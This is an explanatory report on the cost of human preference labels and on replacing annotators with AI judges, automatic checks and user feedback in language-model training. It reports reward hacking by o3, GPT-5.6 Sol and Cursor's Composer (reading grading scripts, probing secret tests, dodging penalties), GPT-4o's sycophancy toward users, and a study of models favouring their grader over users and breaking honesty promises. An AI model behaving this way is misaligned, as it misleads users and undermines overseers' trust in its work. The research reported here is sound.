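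Stiennon and colleagues reported that their training set took thousands of annotator hours and a lot of researchers' time. At two to five minutes per comparison, 64,832 labels would take between 2,200 and 5,400 hours. At 20 dollars an hour, they would cost 43,000 to 108,000 dollars. Training the largest policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, or about 15,000 dollars at an assumed 2 dollars per GPU-hour. The labels would therefore cost several times as much as the computing for one run. For Atari, labels and computing had cost about the same.

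When a company supplies the annotators, their wages are only part of the price. Lambert doesn't say how many labels his example contract of about 500,000 dollars includes. If it included 50,000 labels, each would cost about 10 dollars. If it included 5,000 detailed judgements by specialists, each would cost about 100 dollars. Discarding a sixth of the labels while annotators learn the task would raise the price of each remaining label by 20%.

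Vendors and laboratories publish few current prices, and a first quotation can mislead because, as Lambert notes, vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers. He also thinks laboratories have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data they never used in a final model. A team should therefore calculate its own price per usable label, including the vendor's fee, the time spent checking labels and the labels it discards.

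### Setting a budget from a pilot

A team following the earlier plan for a first project can treat the first 8,000 labels as a pilot and check how fast the reward model is improving before paying for the rest.

1. Collect another 2,000 random comparisons as a test set, on prompts that don't appear in the training data. Have two more people judge 300 of them, to estimate how often annotators agree.
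2. Draw random subsets of the training prompts that contain 2,000 and 4,000 labels, with the smaller subset inside the larger. Fit reward models to each subset and to all 8,000 labels, repeating each fit at least three times with different random seeds.
3. Plot average accuracy against the number of labels, with each doubling an equal distance apart, and draw a straight line through the points.
4. Use the reward models trained on 4,000 and 8,000 labels to pick the best of 16 responses to new prompts, and have annotators compare the picks.
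5. Work out the price of the next doubling and compare it with other ways to spend the money.

Suppose the reward models score 65.0%, 66.5% and 67.8%, so the line rises by 1.4 points each time the number of labels doubles. If each usable label costs 2 dollars, the line predicts the following.

| Total labels | Predicted accuracy | Cost of the added labels | Cost per added point |
|---|---|---|---|
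| 16,000 | 69.2% | $16,000 | $11,000 |
| 32,000 | 70.6% | $32,000 | $23,000 |
| 64,000 | 72.0% | $64,000 | $46,000 |
| 128,000 | 73.4% | $128,000 | $91,000 |

The lower rows are much less certain than they look. If one of the smallest and largest reward models is right and the other wrong on 15% of the test pairs, sampling error from the choice of pairs alone puts the slope between about 0.6 and 2.2 points per doubling, or a gain of 2 to 9 points over four doublings. The pilot is enough to justify buying the next 8,000 or perhaps 24,000 labels, but a contract for 120,000 more should wait until the curve has been measured over more labels.

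Agreement between annotators shows how much further the reward model can improve. If they agree 72% of the time, the result in the last row is possible only if many of their disagreements are mistakes rather than ties. If they agree only 65% of the time, a reward model at 67.8% may already be close to its limit, and the team should improve the annotators' instructions before buying anything else.

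A flat line can have other causes. The small language model may have run out of capacity, and refitting the reward models from a larger one would test this without taking annotator time. A few topics may also account for most of the errors. Checking accuracy separately for each kind of prompt would show this, and the next labels should then go to those topics.

The human comparison in step 4 matters because better accuracy doesn't guarantee better responses. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 780 comparisons. If doubling the labels raises accuracy but people don't prefer the responses it selects, the team has little reason to pay to double the same kind of data again.

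The curve also describes only the starting model's responses. If the reward model's accuracy on fresh comparisons from a later policy falls well below the curve, the next batch should consist mostly of new responses, even if the curve has flattened.

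## When AI judges, automatic checks or users replace annotators

A language model can compare two responses, a program can check an answer, and users show what they like through their ratings and behaviour. All three supply judgements faster and more cheaply than paid annotators do. But each tends to err in a consistent direction, and collecting more judgements doesn't remove that kind of error.

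### From a written principle to a label

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human annotator. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used this method to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. Human guidance on harm came from a few worked examples and 16 written principles, which the researchers called a constitution. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

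The first stage of training produced a better starting model. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It then criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, doing this four times for each prompt. Engineers trained a pretrained model to imitate the rewrites.

The second stage turned the principles into labels:

1. The model from the first stage writes two responses to a prompt.
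2. A judge, which is another language model, receives the prompt, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses marked A and B.
3. Engineers read off the probabilities that the judge gives to the answers "A" and "B", and rescale them to add up to 1.
4. A reward model trains on these probabilities, and reinforcement learning continues as usual.

The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the data.

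The judge's answer contains more information than one annotator's choice, because it includes a degree of confidence. If the judge gives response A a probability $q$, and $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$. Training on a label of 75% moves the score gap towards 1.1, whereas training on a plain choice of A keeps widening it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues got much better results from probabilities than from plain choices, probably because the judge's confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

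Letting the judge reason before answering made larger models more accurate but also nearly certain of every answer. The policy then learned to write more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the score gap implied by the labels at $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for that gap makes the better of two initially equally likely responses 58 times as likely as the other. With a label of 98%, it would be about 80 quadrillion times as likely.

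Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, but the test instructions favoured the assistant trained on AI labels. The human labels came from annotators who had rewarded evasive replies to sensitive questions. For the final tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer replies that engaged with the question and explained any objection. The assistant trained on human labels was therefore judged by a different standard from the one it had learned.

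That mismatch also points to a practical advantage of written principles. Researchers can change a principle by editing a sentence and running the judge again, whereas changing the standard behind a set of human labels means collecting the labels again. Some policies that were trained for too long began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve.

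### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took existing preference datasets for summaries and conversations, had Google's PaLM 2 Large judge the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. Because judges can favour whichever response comes first, the researchers had the model judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives a response a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 55%.

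Human evaluators then compared the policies with the starting model. For harmlessness, they rated each response separately.

| Training signal | Summaries, preferred to starting model | Helpful replies, preferred to starting model | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 64% |
| Human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI labels | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Direct scores from a small AI judge | 74% | 66% | – |

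The small differences between human and AI labels in the first two columns could easily be due to chance, and evaluators showed no clear preference when they compared those two policies directly. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

The last row comes from a method with no reward model. During training, a judge rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives 7 and 8 equal probability, the average is 7.5 before rescaling. The judge wasn't trained on the starting model's responses, so it doesn't go out of date as the policy changes, as a reward model can. But it has to run on every response, and the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

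The near-tie means that AI labels were about as useful as ordinary crowd labels on short texts that most people can judge. Annotators often disagreed with researchers in the two projects that supplied the data, so an AI judge didn't have to be very accurate to match the annotators. The experiment doesn't show that AI labels match careful expert judgements. Lee and colleagues also mixed human and AI labels, which did no better than human labels alone.

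### Sending only some comparisons to people

Mixing human and AI labels at random wastes much of the human effort on comparisons the judge would have got right. It also does little about bias, the main concern in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, which treats an AI label as a cheap substitute for a human one. Suppose people are evenly split between long and short answers, but a judge picks the long one 60% of the time. The estimated preference for long answers would be roughly 60% with a hundred AI labels and almost exactly 60% with a million, and only human labels could reveal that the right figure is 50%.

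*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) divides the work by the AI judge's confidence, accepting its rating when confidence is above a threshold and asking people otherwise. To find the best threshold, the researchers had 475 people rate all 1,918 examples so that they could compare every possible split. The rule depends on the judge's confidence being low when it is wrong, but a judge with a consistent bias may be wrong with high confidence.

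Another way to choose between an AI and a human judge is by the type of question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses a classifier that sends questions to an AI by default, because the AI beats non-experts on most of them. The classifier sends people, who are non-experts with internet access, only the small set of questions that fit one of a few patterns on which they clearly do better. This is a large change from 2022, when human labels were the usual standard for checking an AI judge.

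Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, looked for the judge's mistakes without relying on its confidence. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The reward model can't fit every label, so it learns the patterns that most of them follow, and the labels that contradict those patterns stand out. The pairs then fall into four groups:

- Where the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o, the label stays.
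- Where it strongly disagrees, the program reverses the label.
- People label pairs close to the second group, where the reward model disagrees less strongly or finds no clear difference.
- The remaining doubtful pairs stay out of the next round of training.

A new reward model trains on the trusted AI labels and several copies of each human label, and the process repeats. On the conversations collected for Anthropic's 2022 assistant, this raised accuracy on held-out pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, using 6% of the human labels that full annotation would need. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% of the labels. Xu and colleagues then trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the starting model.

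| Labels used for training | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on chosen pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels clearly help more when they go to likely mistakes. But the method was less selective than the 6% figure suggests, because Xu and colleagues ran it on only a random quarter of the data. People labelled about one pair in four in that quarter, and the final reward model labelled the other three quarters. Much of the saving in human labels came from using a smaller dataset, which a team could do without an AI judge.

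The accuracy figures also look too high for ordinary human labels. Anthropic's final reward model for the 2022 assistant matched annotators on at most 74% of pairs, even with far more human data. The 89.6% accuracy suggests that the labels used as the human answer were much more consistent than fresh annotations would be, so a real project would probably see a smaller gain.

The same study tested the process without human labels. Five rounds on the conversation data raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when people labelled selected pairs.

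Some projects use AI judges to decide how many people should label each pair. For *CropReward* (2026), a dataset about cropping photographs, five AI judges voted on each of 106,995 pairs. Two people labelled a pair when the judges all agreed, four when the vote was one of certain splits with one or two judges dissenting from a majority of at least three, and six when the vote was closest. The annotators never saw the votes. If half of the pairs were unanimous, 30% fell in the middle group and 20% were closest, the average would be 3.4 labels per pair, 43% fewer than if every pair got six. People still see every pair, so they can catch mistakes that all five judges make.

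When a routing system lets an AI judge label the pairs it is confident about, those labels need a separate check. A team could send a random sample of 500 of these pairs to people. If the judge agrees with the human labels 95% of the time, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious problem.

Experts can also write comments instead of choosing. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares full supervision by experts, who commented on a model's work during training, with an AI judge that used fewer expert comments. Fine-tuning the judge on the comments recovered all or nearly all of the benefit of full expert supervision with up to 20 times less expert data. Putting the comments in the judge's prompt used up to 50 times less data but recovered only about a third of the benefit. With a stronger model,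 Claude Haiku 4.5, adding comments to the prompt generally worked no better than giving the judge only its ordinary instructions. The experiments covered only two tasks.

### What a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. A mathematics problem comes with a known answer, and the policy earns a reward of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests. A proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, and simple scripts can check instructions such as a word limit. Each check takes very little compute, so the policy can learn from every episode without anyone labelling its outputs.

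With automatic checks, people write problems, answers or tests instead of judging responses, and one set of tests can grade millions of attempts. The tests have to be better than a human annotator would need, because a policy in training tries so many programs. Suppose the tests accept 2% of wrong programs. If the policy solves 10% of a set of problems, about 15% of the programs that pass are wrong. If the problems are harder and it solves only 1%, about 66% of the programs that pass are wrong, so the same tests mostly reward mistakes.

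Policies can also look for the check that grades them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of OpenAI's o3 that searched their working environment for the grading script and read it. The paper also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

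Automatic checks leave a lot unjudged even when a model passes them without exploiting a flaw in them. Tests can show that a program sorts a list correctly, but not whether another engineer could maintain the code or whether the user needed a sorted list. The studies of step labels found that a correct answer to a mathematics problem can rest on bad reasoning. For tone, tact, relevance and most advice, there is no reference answer to check against.

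Rubrics extend automatic rewards to some of these tasks, and Lambert describes them as a way to bring reinforcement learning to areas without verifiable answers. A rubric lists specific requirements for one prompt, and an AI judge checks each one separately. For a question about a headache, a rubric might give 3 points for listing the symptoms that need urgent care, 2 for asking about current medicines and 1 for plain language. An answer that does the first and last earns 4 points out of 6. This makes judging easier, because the judge answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one. But the points still reflect somebody's preference, in this case that urgent symptoms matter three times as much as plain language.

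GitHub uses a similar approach for Copilot, its coding assistant, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Most of the training examples have no known correct edit, so GitHub's engineers wrote their criteria for a bad suggestion into a grader and use it to train the model.

### Judgements from users

Users far outnumber annotators, and they judge a model's responses in the course of their own work. Some press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Others complain in their next message or keep the text without comment.

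*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train models on users' replies. The model reviews its response in light of the user's reply, and training moves its original behaviour towards what it would have written with that hindsight. For example, if the user replies that they wanted the figures for 2024, an answer with those figures becomes more likely. Models trained this way on real conversations from the WildChat collection followed instructions better, without a reward model or any preference labels. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method that also uses each user's earlier conversations. The method improved responses for individual users, but the experiments used a fixed set of conversations and didn't keep updating a model in use.

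Ratings from users are a poor sample of opinion, because most users never rate a response. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, but only 1% of them rate the response, compared with 5% of dissatisfied users. Then 56% of the ratings will be negative. Comparing the ratings of two models partly corrects for this bias, provided that both models attract the same kind of raters.

A harder problem is that users rate a response before they know how well it worked. Someone who gets confident but wrong tax advice may thank the model today and discover the mistake months later. Users may also enjoy praise they didn't deserve, and adding more users would not correct for that.

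### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

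The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable responses, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a small example shows how adding one signal can change a model's behaviour abruptly. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings are worth 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight $w$, the honest reply leads by

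$$(1.0 + 0.5w) - (0.7 + 0.9w) = 0.3 - 0.4w$$

The honest reply leads by 0.1 at $w = 0.5$ and trails by 0.1 at $w = 1$. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.02$, as in InstructGPT, the best policy goes from favouring the honest reply by 148 to 1 to favouring the flattering one by the same ratio. Real training does not go that far, but a moderate change in the weights can still reverse which behaviour it encourages.

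OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this. OpenAI released the update based on the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

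The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

A test on users couldn't have caught this failure, because it measured the same thing as the new reward. A few expert testers with no stake in being flattered judged the model more accurately. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

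### Retraining every few hours

The most frequent documented retraining on user behaviour comes from Cursor, a coding tool. Its Tab model suggests the next edit whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the resulting model's release to September 2025.

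The reward has to teach the model when to stay silent as well as what to suggest. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The designers can set any other threshold by changing the two rewards.

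The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted almost the same number as before. The improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected, each of which would have interrupted their work.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In a live comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

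Such short cycles largely solve the problem of outdated labels, because nearly all the data comes from the current model. They suit tasks where users react quickly. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour, but an agent that works alone for half a day can't get its user's verdict until it has finished.

Fast cycles also give a model many chances to find gaps in the reward. Composer found two:

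- Engineers had discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. The engineers now count those requests as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits. Composer learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

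Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that exploits are more likely to be caught when real people need the work done, and that each attempt works like a bug report. This holds for code, where users soon notice if nothing works, but not for flattery, because the users being misled are the ones giving the ratings.

### Can a model judge its own kind?

The most common objection to AI judges is that they share blind spots with the models they train. If neither model has learned that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, the judge will approve advice to take it, and training will make that advice more common. Xu and colleagues tried and failed to improve labels without people, which is consistent with this objection.

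Models can learn from judges no larger than themselves. When Lee and colleagues used a judge of the same size as the policy, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, close to the 71% for a much larger judge. For helpful replies, the starting model itself gave the direct scores, and the trained model won 66% of comparisons. Models are often more reliable at recognising good answers than at writing them, so training a model on its own judgements can make its good answers more frequent. Facts and standards the model lacks have to come from a person, a program or a reference source.

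A second objection is that a judge may favour text in its own style. Using different models for different jobs reduces this risk. *CropReward* used judges from outside the group of models that proposed the crops, and Xu and colleagues labelled with one company's model and evaluated with another's. But judges from different companies can still both favour long or confident answers. A direct test is to have people and the judge compare the same pairs, each with one response from the judge's own family of models. If the judge prefers that response in 60% of pairs and people prefer it in 52%, the 8-point difference is an estimate of the bias.

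The policy can also exploit any judge, as the stock phrases in Constitutional AI showed. This is a reason to set aside some human judgements that are never used in training. It doesn't favour either source of labels, because reward models trained on human labels have the same weakness.

### Learning what the grader wants

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether a model learns the tasks or learns to work out what its grader rewards and do that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader to tell them apart.

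They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of writing code and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy writes code in the style its grader supposedly likes, and $R_2$ is how often the second copy uses that same style when its grader dislikes it, the measure is

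$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model favours the grader over users. Setting the two against each other matters because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. The researchers first tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

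They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Their responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little.

In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

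| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both cases, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was therefore most honest when it believed its developers cared more about finishing the task.

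These versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a released model receives, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The grader in the documents checked code automatically, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models treat human judges. Højmark and colleagues still expect the problem to extend further. They count reward models as graders, and they suggest that a chat model trained on human preferences may be most aware of its grader in conversation.

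More labels of the usual kind wouldn't remove this tendency. A model that correctly predicts what its grader favours earns the same reward as one whose goal is to help, so ordinary training doesn't favour either one. To distinguish them, evaluators need cases where what the grader favours differs from what the developers want, but a model that recognises such a case as a test may behave well only for the test.

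### What the leading laboratories disclose

People still judge responses for at least one leading laboratory. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, crowd workers choose preferred responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The card also states that training after pretraining aims for behaviour that fits Claude's constitution, the current successor to the short list of principles from 2022. It doesn't give the number of preference labels in its account of training, or the share of the judging that models do.

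OpenAI's 2025 account of the GPT-4o update describes rewards from many sources, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with the company's written rules and popularity with users. Experts also interact with each model before release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and in its safety overview it attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company also said this was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. "Supervising" could mean grading responses, watching for problems during the run, or both.

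Both companies have published summaries of their training data under the EU's AI Act. The table compares Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Source of data | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Used in reinforcement learning | Not mentioned |
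| Users | Chats and coding sessions, if users send feedback or allow it | ChatGPT and Codex interactions, subject to settings and opt-outs |
| Professionals | Not mentioned | Help to create examples of real work |
| Other AI models | Synthetic data, some from unreleased models | Synthetic data from GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and specialised models |
| Number of preference labels | Not given | Not given |

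The entry for preference data could cover judgements by people, models or both. OpenAI's summary has no such entry, but that doesn't show the company has stopped using human preferences, because the form has no separate question about them.

These documents leave out most of what an outsider would need to compare the laboratories' practice with the published experiments, including how many human labels the laboratories buy, how often they collect them, and how much weight they give them relative to automatic checks and AI judges. The documents also leave unclear whether human choices still train reward models directly or mainly serve to test and correct AI judges.
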